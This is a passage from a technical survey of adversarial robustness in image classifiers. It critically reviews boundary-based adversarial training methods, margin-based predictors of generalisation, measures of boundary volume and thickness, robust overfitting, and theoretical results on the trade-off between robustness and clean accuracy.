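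Compared with TRADES, the method it extends, HAT gains 3.8 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.8 points of robustness. That is about 0.2 points of robustness lost per point of clean accuracy gained, again a much lower rate than when changing β.

### Points part of the way along

Wang and Liu's RPAT and the more recent RAAT, both described in the previous section, also use blended images but don't give the blends a fixed label. Their gains over ReBAT on CIFAR-100 are small. With a variant of ResNet-18, RPAT has 56.43% clean accuracy and 27.63% under AutoAttack, compared with 56.13% and 27.60% for ReBAT. Adding RAAT's components to ReBAT's code gives 56.92% and 28.08%. The network trained with first-crossing examples has 5.6 points more clean accuracy and 1.5 points less robustness than this version of RAAT. The newer methods are therefore better when robustness matters most, but first-crossing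 examples are still useful when clean accuracy matters more.

### Moving features instead of pixels

LADDER looks for the boundary inside the network. Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022), in *LADDER*, argue that pixel perturbations add noise, and that moving an image's internal features across the boundary gives cleaner and more varied examples. The method has five steps:

1. Take the features $z$ that enter the last layer of an ordinarily trained network.
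2. Fit a linear classifier, a support vector machine, to separate two classes using these features. Its boundary is flat, so it has a single normal direction $v$.
3. Move the features a distance $s$ along the normal, with a learned weight $a$ for each feature: $z' = z + s\,(a \odot v)$.
4. Use a separate generator network to turn the new features back into an image.
5. Retrain the classifier on original and generated images with equal weight, keeping the original labels.

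Step 3 does not limit how much the picture changes. In one series of generated digits, a 2 gradually turns into a 3, and Zhou and colleagues say that the pictures near the boundary are hard even for people to label. They consider such pictures helpful for filling in the space around the boundary. But the loss still uses the original label, so a large enough $s$ would teach the network to call a 3 a 2. On MNIST this did limited damage, since clean accuracy varied by only 1.56 points as $s$ went from 0.1 to 20.

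Zhou and colleagues focus mainly on attackers who cannot see the model, as when a company offers a classifier as an online service. In their main tests, the attacker makes adversarial examples without access to the defended network. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, no access | AutoAttack, no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.99% | 56.87% | 42.31% |
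| PGD examples | 79.12% | not reported | 69.37% |
| C&W examples | 84.53% | 79.46% | 77.55% |
| LADDER | 85.92% | 60.18% | 47.75% |
| TRADES | 74.32% | 73.89% | 73.79% |
| TRADES with LADDER | 80.70% | 77.04% | 76.78% |

Training with LADDER gives 6.8 points more clean accuracy than training on PGD examples, but the resulting network is only slightly more robust than one with no defence. Training on C&W examples gives 1.4 points less clean accuracy than LADDER, but about 30 points more accuracy against AutoAttack. C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, so its examples also tend to lie near the boundary. These results support training on near-boundary examples, but favour making them by perturbing pixels rather than features.

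Zhou and colleagues summarise their results by ranking the methods on clean accuracy and on accuracy under each attack, then averaging the ranks. Average ranks don't show how large the differences are. On SVHN, LADDER comes first with an average rank of 3.71, but the undefended network is close behind at 4.00, ahead of training on PGD examples at 4.17. Against PGD, LADDER's accuracy is 16.82%, slightly below the undefended network's 17.16%.

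The gains in clean accuracy also depend on weak baselines. On MNIST, LADDER reaches 99.12%, compared with 90.79% for training on PGD examples. That gap is weak evidence about adversarial training in general, because the PGD-trained MNIST network in the GAN study discussed below has 99.1% clean accuracy. LADDER improves on ordinary training only on CelebA, where the network classifies faces as smiling or not smiling. Its accuracy there is 91.95%, compared with 91.40% for ordinary training.

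It is also unclear how much the boundary's normal contributes. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a random direction, the MNIST network had the same average rank, but the normal did better on SVHN and CelebA.

Giving the attacker access to the network removes most of LADDER's robustness. On MNIST, its accuracy under PGD falls from 49.20% to 9.02%. After training, a LADDER network is an ordinary classifier with no generator in front of it, so standard PGD can attack it directly. The LADDER paper reports standard attacks with full access only on MNIST.

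The LADDER paper tested only one attack designed for its defence. The attack used LADDER's own method to generate examples against the LADDER-trained networks, again with full access. Accuracy was 98.23% on MNIST, 74.04% on SVHN and 89.80% on CelebA, all well above the undefended networks. But the networks had trained on this kind of example, so the result is little evidence of how they would perform against other attacks.

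The most useful result may come from combining the method with TRADES, which raises clean accuracy by 6.4 points and accuracy against AutoAttack by 3 points over TRADES alone. But the TRADES network has an unusually low clean accuracy of 74.32%, about five points below Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18, and the attacker again has no access. It would be worth testing the combined network against an attacker with full access and comparing it with a stronger baseline.

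### Images from a generator

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, generate new images near the boundary instead of altering existing ones. A conditional GAN is a pair of networks, one that generates images of a requested class and one that tries to tell them from real images. Sun and colleagues add a term to the generator's loss that pulls the classifier's predicted probabilities $p$ on the generated images towards the uniform distribution $U$:

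$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. The classifier then trains on the original data and the generated images, using the requested class as the label for each generated image.

The method works as intended in Sun and colleagues' two-class example, because a uniform prediction over two classes is a tie, which puts the image on the decision boundary. With ten classes, a uniform prediction is a ten-way tie, but most of the boundary consists of ties between two classes. An image with a probability of 0.4996 for each of two classes and 0.0001 for each of the other eight is exactly on the boundary, yet its divergence from the uniform prediction is 5.2. That is only slightly lower than the 6.0 for an image that the classifier assigns to one class with a probability of 0.9991.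 The added term therefore barely rewards the generator for finding ordinary boundary points.

The reported robustness is remarkable. On CIFAR-10, the classifier has 80.9% clean accuracy and 80.2% under PGD, which would put it more than six points above the top RobustBench entry. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- PGD ran for only eight steps on CIFAR-10.
- Tripling the size of a single-step attack from 0.01 to 0.03 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.
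- Accuracy under C&W was 80.7%. C&W has no fixed radius, so a successful run should fool nearly any classifier on nearly every image.
- On MNIST, accuracy was 97.3% under a single-step attack of size 0.4, at which people relabel many digits after suitable changes.

The same results show that accuracy under PGD can overstate robustness. Defensive distillation, an older defence, scores 75.1% under PGD but 0.0% under C&W. Sun and colleagues also estimate the average smallest perturbation that fools each network, and distillation comes second on CIFAR-10 with 1.84, far above the PGD-trained network's 0.41. Since C&W fooled the distilled network every time, the search behind this estimate probably missed many successful perturbations. Masked gradients would explain the results for both distillation and the GAN method. Attacks adapted to each defence could rule this out, but the paper includes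 none.

Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced accuracy on clean images from 81.7% to 80.9% on CIFAR-10, from 99.2% to 97.7% on MNIST and from 90.9% to 85.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Clean accuracy was still higher than after PGD training on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but that comparison means little without evidence that the method makes models robust.

### A class for the space between classes

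These methods all assign each point near the boundary to one of the original classes. PadNet, which Armon Barton proposed in 2018, instead trains a separate "padding class" for the space near the decision boundary. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) also adds "dummy classes", which can relax the requirement that a model make the same prediction throughout every norm ball. The paper adopts the common explanation that this requirement complicates the boundary, especially for images close to another class.

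Suppose a cat is at 0, a dog is at 4, and the extra class covers positions from 1.5 to 2.5. If an attack moves the cat to 1.8, the network classifies it as neither a cat nor a dog. A test could count this as an error, as a successful refusal to answer, or as a correct answer if the network can trace the point back to "cat". Measuring clean accuracy involves the same choice when an unperturbed cat is at 1.8. Scores for such a network are comparable with an ordinary classifier's only if the clean and adversarial tests both count a refusal as an error.

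The attack also needs to change, because if a refusal counts as safe, PGD can waste steps pushing images into the extra class, where the loss for the correct label is already high. A fair test would use attacks that target each of the original wrong classes in turn, but not the extra one.

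## Does distance from the boundary predict generalisation?

The ordinary margin is a poor predictor of how well a network will classify new images. A margin measured only along the directions in which real images vary is a much better one. But training that simply enlarges margins has not raised accuracy on clean images, so a margin may predict accuracy without causing it.

Generalisation means two things in this field. A network generalises to clean inputs if it is about as accurate on new, unperturbed images as on its training images. Its robustness generalises if its accuracy under attack, called robust accuracy, is also about the same on new images as on training images. Late in adversarial training, clean accuracy on test images often keeps rising slowly while robust accuracy on them falls.

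### Why a large margin should help

If a training image has a margin of $r$, any new image of the same class within $r$ of it gets the right label. A larger margin therefore extends this guarantee to a larger neighbourhood around the training image.

For linear classifiers there is a stronger argument, which underlies support vector machines: a large margin limits how much a classifier can memorise. Take $k$ inputs, each at most $R$ from the origin. Suppose that for every way of labelling them +1 or −1, some flat boundary through the origin separates them with an ℓ2 margin of at least γ. If $w$ is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, then $y_i(w \cdot x_i) \ge \gamma$ for every input. Adding these up gives

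$$k\gamma \;\le\; w \cdot \sum_i y_i x_i \;\le\; \Big\|\sum_i y_i x_i\Big\|_2.$$

Now choose the labels by flipping coins. The cross terms cancel on average, so the average squared length of the sum is at most $kR^2$, and at least one labelling has a sum no longer than $R\sqrt{k}$. For that labelling $k\gamma \le R\sqrt{k}$, and so

$$k \le \frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

A linear classifier that must keep a margin of γ can fit arbitrary labels on only a limited number of inputs of bounded norm, however many dimensions the inputs have. If it fits far more inputs than that, it has probably found a pattern that also holds for new data.

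Neither argument applies well to deep networks. A new photograph usually differs from every training photograph by far more than the margin, so few new images fall inside the protected neighbourhoods. The memorisation argument requires a linear classifier, and Mouton (2024) notes in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that no comparable theory exists for deep networks.

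The shortest path to the boundary may also run in a direction in which the data never vary. Suppose the first of two inputs is near +1 for one class and near −1 for the other, and the second is always 0, like a border pixel that is black in every MNIST digit. Classifiers with the scores $x_1$ and $x_1 + 10x_2$ give the same answer on all such data, so they have the same test accuracy. But at the input (1, 0), the ℓ2 margin is 1 for $x_1$ and about 0.1 for $x_1 + 10x_2$.

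Margins can shrink while accuracy improves. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track the average margins of 1,000 training and 1,000 test images from Fashion-MNIST. Margins jumped after the first epoch of ordinary training, then declined while test error was still falling. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline. DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the margin, so part of the trend could come from changes in how well it finds the nearest point on the boundary.

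Training and test images also had about the same margins throughout, so the average margin did not reveal a gap between the two sets. Distance was more informative about individual images, since misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary, on the wrong side, than correctly classified ones.

### Ranking 550 networks

Mouton tested margins on the networks from a 2020 competition called Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. The competition has 550 image classifiers in eight groups. The networks in each group learned from the same dataset but differ in settings such as depth, width, dropout and learning rate. Every network classifies at least 99% of its training images correctly, so the task is to predict from the networks and their training data which ones do best on test images.

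The study compared the ordinary margin in input space with *hidden margins*, distances to the boundary measured in the activations of an inner layer. Hidden margins need rescaling before comparison because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten makes the hidden margin ten times larger without changing any of the network's answers. Mouton therefore divided each margin by the overall spread of the layer's activations.

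Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, added a *constrained margin*. They found the directions in which the training images vary most, known as principal components, and measured the distance to the boundary along these directions only. With the components as the rows of a matrix $P$, the linear estimate of the distance is

$$d(x) = \frac{z^y(x) - z^{y'}(x)}{\big\|P\,(\nabla_x z^y(x) - \nabla_x z^{y'}(x))\big\|_2}.$$

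In the example with the constant second input, the first input is the only principal component, and the constrained margin is 1 for both classifiers. For the real networks, Mouton and colleagues repeated this estimate in small steps, as DeepFool does, using three to eight components per dataset.

They averaged each kind of margin over up to 5,000 training images, ranked the networks by that average, and compared this ranking with the ranking by test accuracy. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the two. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation is a standard way of rescaling activations during training.

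| Dataset | Range of test accuracy | Ordinary margin | Hidden margin, first layer | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.8–86.3% | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| SVHN | 70.3–95.1% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 53.9–67.9% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 25.3–66.7% | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Oxford Flowers | 58.4–73.9% | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
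| Oxford Pets | 44.8–51.8% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4–93.6% | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 84.4–93.1% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.24 means that the ordinary margin puts about 62% of pairs of networks in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The constrained margin orders about 83% correctly. The ordinary margin's figures come from a one-step linear estimate. A more accurate measurement, using DeepFool's iterative search, predicted test accuracy less well.

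The average for hidden margins overstates how well they predict generalisation, because it uses the first layer, which was chosen for working best on these same networks. With the last layer, the average falls to 0.35. On CINIC-10 with batch normalisation, the first layer scores 0.80 and the last 0.11, but on the first CIFAR-10 group the first scores 0.58 and the last 0.83. Someone with a new set of networks would not know which layer to use. Mouton and colleagues chose their method for selecting components on the first four groups and tested it on the other four, where the constrained margin's average is 0.68.

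The constrained margin predicts generalisation poorly for networks trained on CINIC-10 without batch normalisation, and nobody has identified why. It is also a poor way to compare networks of different depths. On CIFAR-10, the relationship between margin and accuracy differs between networks with two convolutional layers and those with six.

A further experiment used ten components at a time, in descending order of the variation they explain. On the first CIFAR-10 group, the correlation between margin and test accuracy fell and eventually became negative. On CINIC-10, the margins became much smaller. The boundary is therefore closest in directions in which images vary little, and its distance in those directions is least useful for predicting accuracy on new images.

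How well the ordinary margin predicts accuracy also depends on what differs between the networks. When Mouton varied only the width of the layers, wider networks had larger margins and generalised better. In the competition's groups, many settings change at once, and this relationship mostly disappears. Mislabelling some training images shrank the margins and hurt generalisation. Replacing some images with random noise also produced training examples with small margins, but there the small margins were a false sign of poor generalisation.

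### Adversarial examples that stay among real images

The constrained margin builds on an idea tested by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They assume that realistic images lie on a *data manifold*, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. An ordinary attack can leave this surface, for instance by changing border pixels that are black in every real digit. An *on-manifold adversarial example* stays on it. With $f$ for the classifier's answer and $p$ for the true distribution of the data, it is an altered image $\tilde{x}$ with

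$$f(\tilde{x}) \ne y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every other class } y'.$$

The second condition requires the original label to remain the most likely one, which ordinary norm-ball attacks assume without checking.

To find such examples, Stutz and colleagues trained a pair of networks for each class. An encoder turns an image into a short code $z$, and a decoder turns codes back into images. The attack changes the code instead of the pixels:

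$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big).$$

Each decoder has learned only one class, so the new image should still belong to that class. The attack might remove the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. The FONTS dataset, built for an exact test, consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A known formula rotates, shifts and stretches each letter, so the manifold is known too.

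Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles. On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold to an attacked image was nearly always the original image, so almost none of the perturbation resembled a realistic change to the letter.

Stutz and colleagues trained the same network on between 250 and 40,000 images, five times for each size. More data reduced both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, which look for realistic images that the network mislabels. The two fall together almost by definition, because such an image would count as a test error if it were in the test set. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed as the test error fell.

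This last result may reflect a ceiling effect, because the ordinary attacks had an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, at which an undefended network on MNIST already has zero robust accuracy. But Stutz and colleagues reached the same conclusion on the CelebA faces when they measured the average perturbation size needed for a successful attack, which has no such ceiling.

Training on on-manifold examples provides more direct evidence, because researchers can change the network and then measure the effect. It lowered test error considerably on FONTS, most of all with few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoders approximated the manifold less well. Replacing the decoders with rotations, shifts and other simple transformations, chosen to fool the network, restored the gain on both datasets. Training with these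 transformations also worked better than training with random ones of the same kind, so some of the benefit comes from finding realistic images that the network gets wrong.

### The size of the boundary

Margins describe the decision boundary only at the points nearest the data. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measure the boundary's size, which they call its *volume*. In two dimensions this is the boundary's length, and in $n$ dimensions it is the $(n-1)$-dimensional equivalent. They expect a model with a simpler boundary to have a smaller boundary volume and to generalise better.

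Nobody can measure the boundary's volume directly in thousands of dimensions, so researchers estimate it from the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 implies that the set of points within a small distance ε of a smooth boundary has a volume of about 2ε times the volume of the boundary itself. In a unit square with ε = 0.01, the layer around a straight boundary of length 1 has an area of 0.02, while the layer around a zigzag boundary of length 1.4 has an area of about 0.028.

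The size of the layer is then a matter of random sampling. With $A(x)$ for the closest adversarial example that an attack finds from $x$, the volume in a region $U$ is

$$\mathrm{Bvol}_\varepsilon(N, U) = \mathrm{Volume}(U) \cdot P\big(d(x, A(x)) \le \varepsilon \mid x \in U\big).$$

Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 random points for each measurement and attacked each point with a single gradient step. The sampling error does not grow with the number of dimensions. But a failed attack makes the estimate too low, and single-step attacks fail more often far from the data, where gradients can vanish.

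The measurements covered three regions: the whole space of possible images, small cubes around the training images, and small cubes around points on the boundary between classes. These boundary points were found by repeatedly halving the line between two training images with different labels. Measurements over the whole space were too noisy to be useful.

The experiments varied dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step. The share ranged from 0 to 0.5, with ten networks at each setting, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was generally smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes mostly rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving.

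Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On MNIST, the best accuracy again came near a minimum around the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy came near a maximum of the volume between classes. On CIFAR-10, three small peaks in accuracy lined up with three dips in a noisy curve.

Burfitt and colleagues state in their abstract that boundary volume is "inversely proportional to classification accuracy" in convolutional networks, a much stronger claim than these results support. They also count both minima and maxima, in either of two measurements, as agreeing with the best accuracy. Because the curves are noisy and there are few dropout rates, some of these matches could be coincidence.

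### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, look at how gradually a network changes its mind near the boundary. Their 2020 paper defines *boundary thickness* by following a straight line between two inputs, $x_r$ and $x_s$, that the network assigns to classes $i$ and $j$. With $p_i$ and $p_j$ for the predicted probabilities, thickness is the average length of the part of the line on which class $i$ leads by between α and β:

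$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < p_i(x(t)) - p_j(x(t)) < \beta\}\, dt\right], \quad x(t) = t x_r + (1-t) x_s.$$

In the experiments, $x_r$ is a random training image and $x_s$ is an adversarial example made from it with an ℓ2 attack that targets a random wrong class. The usual limits are α = 0 and β = 0.75, so thickness is the distance over which the lead falls from 0.75 to 0.

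Thickness equals the margin when $x_s$ is the nearest boundary point, α is 0 and β is 1, because the whole line then counts. With a lower β, thickness also depends on how steeply the probabilities change. For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4), a lead of 0.75 corresponds to a score of log 7, or about 1.95. The score changes by 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so the thickness is 1.95/5 = 0.39. Multiplying the weights by ten reduces the thickness to 0.039 but does not move the boundary, so the input (1, 1) still has a margin of 1.4.

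Yang and colleagues measured boundary thickness in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied one setting at a time: the learning rate, two penalties on large weights, early stopping, and cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller drop in robust accuracy from training to test images. The average margin did not distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones.

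Robust accuracy is by definition the share of test inputs whose margin exceeds the radius, so that last finding cannot be true of margins in general. Yang and colleagues measured margins along the direction of one attack and averaged them. An average can stay the same while many margins fall below 8/255, if others grow.

The link between boundary thickness and robustness could come from the size of the networks' scores. Weight penalties and early stopping both limit how large scores grow, and smaller scores make the boundary thicker even if no input is farther from it. Rescaling every network to the same average score before measuring thickness would separate the effect of score size from that of distance.

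### Why robust accuracy falls during training

Robustness fails to generalise in robust overfitting, where robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. The fall usually begins soon after the first cut to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Stopping training when robust test accuracy peaks avoids most of the fall, but does not explain why it happens.

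Explanations differ mainly in what they blame:

- *Too little data.* Learning to be robust may take more examples than learning to be accurate. Stutz and colleagues lend this some support, since adversarial training on FONTS needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training.
- *Hard images.* The network may memorise definite labels for images it cannot learn properly. Temporal ensembling, described in the previous section, tries to prevent this by softening the labels.
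- *Easy images.* The weight-perturbation method in the same section instead concentrates on images whose loss is already small.
- *A mismatch in strength.* ReBAT's explanation is that the network becomes too good at fitting the training attacks once the learning rate drops.
- *Wrong labels.* If some perturbations change what an image shows, its original label becomes noise for the network to memorise.

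Remedies based on several of these explanations reduce robust overfitting, even though some of the explanations attribute it to opposite kinds of image. A remedy's success is therefore weak evidence for the explanation behind it, since almost anything that makes memorisation harder may help.

A thin boundary is equally consistent with most explanations of robust overfitting. Yang and colleagues found that in ordinary training the boundary became thinner each time the learning rate dropped, which matches the usual timing of robust overfitting. But a network that memorises its training set also tends to become more confident, and that alone makes the boundary thinner, so overfitting may cause the thinning rather than result from it.

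Yang and colleagues also tried to thicken the boundary. *Mixup* trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Their *noisy mixup* sometimes replaces one of the images with random noise, which has its own class, "NONE". On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on images with blur, weather effects and other common corruptions from 78.5% to 83.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 96.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 2.0% to 11.7%, still far below what adversarial training achieves. The extra class may also have weakened the PGD attack by drawing perturbed images towards it. Noisy mixup changes the training data as well as the thickness, so the gains may not be due to thickness.

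### Moving the boundary on purpose

The rankings of trained networks show only correlation. To limit misleading correlations, the competition that supplied the 550 networks held pairs of settings fixed and scored how much a measure still helped predict which network generalises better. On this scale of 0 to 100, the constrained margin averages 27.0 across the four test groups and the best earlier method averages 24.2, so most of the difference between networks remains unexplained. Mouton and colleagues think a larger constrained margin may always help generalisation, but they did not train networks to have one.

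Elsayed and colleagues introduced a loss that directly enlarges the ordinary margin. Mouton reports that it increased margins without significantly improving test accuracy on standard data. It did help when some training labels were wrong.

Whether the training examples lie on the data manifold explains this result fairly well, along with some of the mixed results of boundary-focused training. Methods such as DyART train on the nearest boundary points, which mostly lie off the manifold. Pushing the boundary away from these points protects against attacks but changes few predictions on real images. First-crossing examples are also off the manifold. Training on them probably gives higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training because they distort the images less, not because they add new realistic images to the training data.

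LADDER is closer to on-manifold training because it generates new images from altered features. Consistent with this, it had higher clean accuracy but lower robustness than PGD training. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still below that of ordinary training, perhaps because its generator produced unrealistic images.

DyART and MMA both train on points that are mostly off the data manifold, so the manifold does not explain why DyART is so much more robust. A more likely reason is that DyART finds the boundary and computes the margin gradient more accurately.

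Realistic images can also improve robustness when training combines them with off-manifold attacks. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, extra training images did little for robustness to ordinary attacks, except in networks trained on such attacks. DyART's large gain in robustness from generated images fits this exception.

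## Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

On CIFAR-10, the apparent loss of clean accuracy from robust training has become small. The leading network on RobustBench is only about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the ordinarily trained network on the same list, though the best ordinary networks are more accurate than the one listed. Theorists have proved that accuracy and robustness must conflict in some artificial tasks but need not in others. Whether they conflict depends largely on whether a permitted perturbation can turn an input into one that more probably belongs to another class.

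### Splitting robust error in two

An attack can succeed on an input for two reasons. The classifier may already get the unperturbed input wrong, or it may get the input right but give a different answer somewhere within ε. In the second case the input lies within ε of the decision boundary. No input belongs to both cases, so their probabilities add up:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \Pr(\text{correct, but within } \epsilon \text{ of the boundary}).$$

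Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the last term the *boundary error* and base TRADES on this identity. The boundary error equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so readers can calculate it from any results table that reports both.

The identity holds for every classifier, and both terms can be zero, so it does not show that lowering one raises the other. The paper uses an example to show this. Inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, which is cut into strips of width ε with alternating labels. With ε = 0.1 there are ten strips, five negative and five positive.

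The classifier with the best clean accuracy changes its answer at the edge of every strip. It makes no clean errors, but every input is within 0.1 of an edge, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% clean error and no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%. No classifier can have a lower robust error. If $x$ is in a negative strip, then $x + 0.1$ is in the next positive one. A classifier that is correct and robust at $x$ must also answer "negative" at $x + 0.1$, which is wrong there. It can therefore be both correct and robust on at most one input of each such pair.

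The example is less troubling than it looks, because the perturbations change the correct label. The first classifier is right at every point the attacker can reach, and its robust error is 100% only because the error is measured against the original label. The same problem arose with the relabelled digits.

### The TRADES loss

Both errors in the identity are counts of inputs, so neither has a useful gradient. TRADES replaces them with smoother quantities. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y$ = +1 and −1, and the classifier outputs the sign of its score $f(x)$.

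1. A clean error means $f(x)\,y \le 0$. TRADES replaces the count with a loss φ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, so the average loss is never lower than the error rate.
2. An input lies within ε of the boundary when some $x'$ in its ball has a score of the opposite sign or zero, which means $f(x)f(x') \le 0$. Applying φ to the worst such product gives an upper bound on the boundary error.
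3. A constant λ sets the balance between the two.

The result is

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

With more than two classes, both terms become cross-entropies, and the second is weighted by 1/λ, called β in earlier sections. TRADES compares the network's output at the perturbed point with its output at the original point, whereas ordinary adversarial training compares the perturbed output with the label.

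Step 2 has a side effect. The boundary error counts only correctly classified inputs, but the second term of the loss applies to all inputs. When the network misclassifies an image, training on that term encourages it to give the same wrong answer throughout the ball. This may be one reason TRADES loses clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their bound is the tightest possible in general. When they measured it on a task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s, the robust error was about 0.006 and the bound was about 0.006 higher, or roughly twice as large.

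They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The last column below follows from the identity.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 2 to 5 lowers the boundary error by 5.9 points but raises the clean error by 3.5, so robust accuracy rises by only 2.4. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, increasing the weight across its full range lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. The trade-off, whatever its cause, is much stronger on CIFAR-10 than on the easier MNIST digits.

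### A task where no classifier can have both

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ = 0.95 and −$y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η$y$ and standard deviation 1.

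Let $d$ be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03$y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the other class. The average then has mean −0.03$y$, and its sign matches the label about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

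Combining the features doesn't avoid the problem. Consider an input whose strong feature points to +1 while its weak features look like those of class −1. In unperturbed data, this is a negative example whose strong feature came out wrong, which happens to 5% of negatives. Under attack, it is a positive example whose strong feature came out right, which happens to 95% of positives. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart. The second is 19 times as common, so each point of clean accuracy gained on such inputs costs 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most

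$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%. Extra training data would not raise these limits, because they apply to every classifier.

As with the strips, the attacker produces inputs that would normally belong to the other class. If the same input occurred without an attack, its 10,000 weak features would make the other label overwhelmingly likely, whatever the value of the strong feature. A robust classifier has to ignore that evidence because an attacker can fake it.

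Tsipras and colleagues suspect that images contain many such features, useful to a network but invisible to people. Their experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST fit this view. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, but adversarial training did not. Ordinary training on just the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

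### A conflict that affects only simple classifiers

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposes instead that a robust and accurate classifier exists but is more complicated than the ones people train. In the paper's first example, each of $n$ features equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5.

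A linear classifier can add up the features and predict the sign of the sum. For $n$ = 100,000, the sum averages 2,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the classifier is almost never wrong. Random noise of size 0.5 on every feature has little effect because it mostly cancels, but an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.5 in the same direction can move the sum by 50,000.

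Rounding each feature to −1 or +1 before adding removes the attack, because a change of 0.5 cannot turn a +1 into a −1, and so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

Linear classifiers can't round, and for them the trade-off is steep. One that uses a single feature has 51% clean and 51% robust accuracy. Adding up three features gives 51.5% and 13%, and adding up 101 gives about 58% and almost zero. Nakkiran proves a general version for linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, with a constant γ that does not depend on $n$:

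$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1.$$

Rounding adds very little complexity to a classifier, but in a second example robustness requires a far more complex one. Each input contains a long puzzle and, in one extra feature, a faint copy of the answer, which is also the label. A classifier that reads the copy has perfect clean accuracy. A small perturbation can erase the copy, so a robust classifier has to solve the puzzle. Such a classifier exists, but for a suitably hard puzzle its running time grows exponentially with the puzzle's length, which makes it impossible to run in practice.

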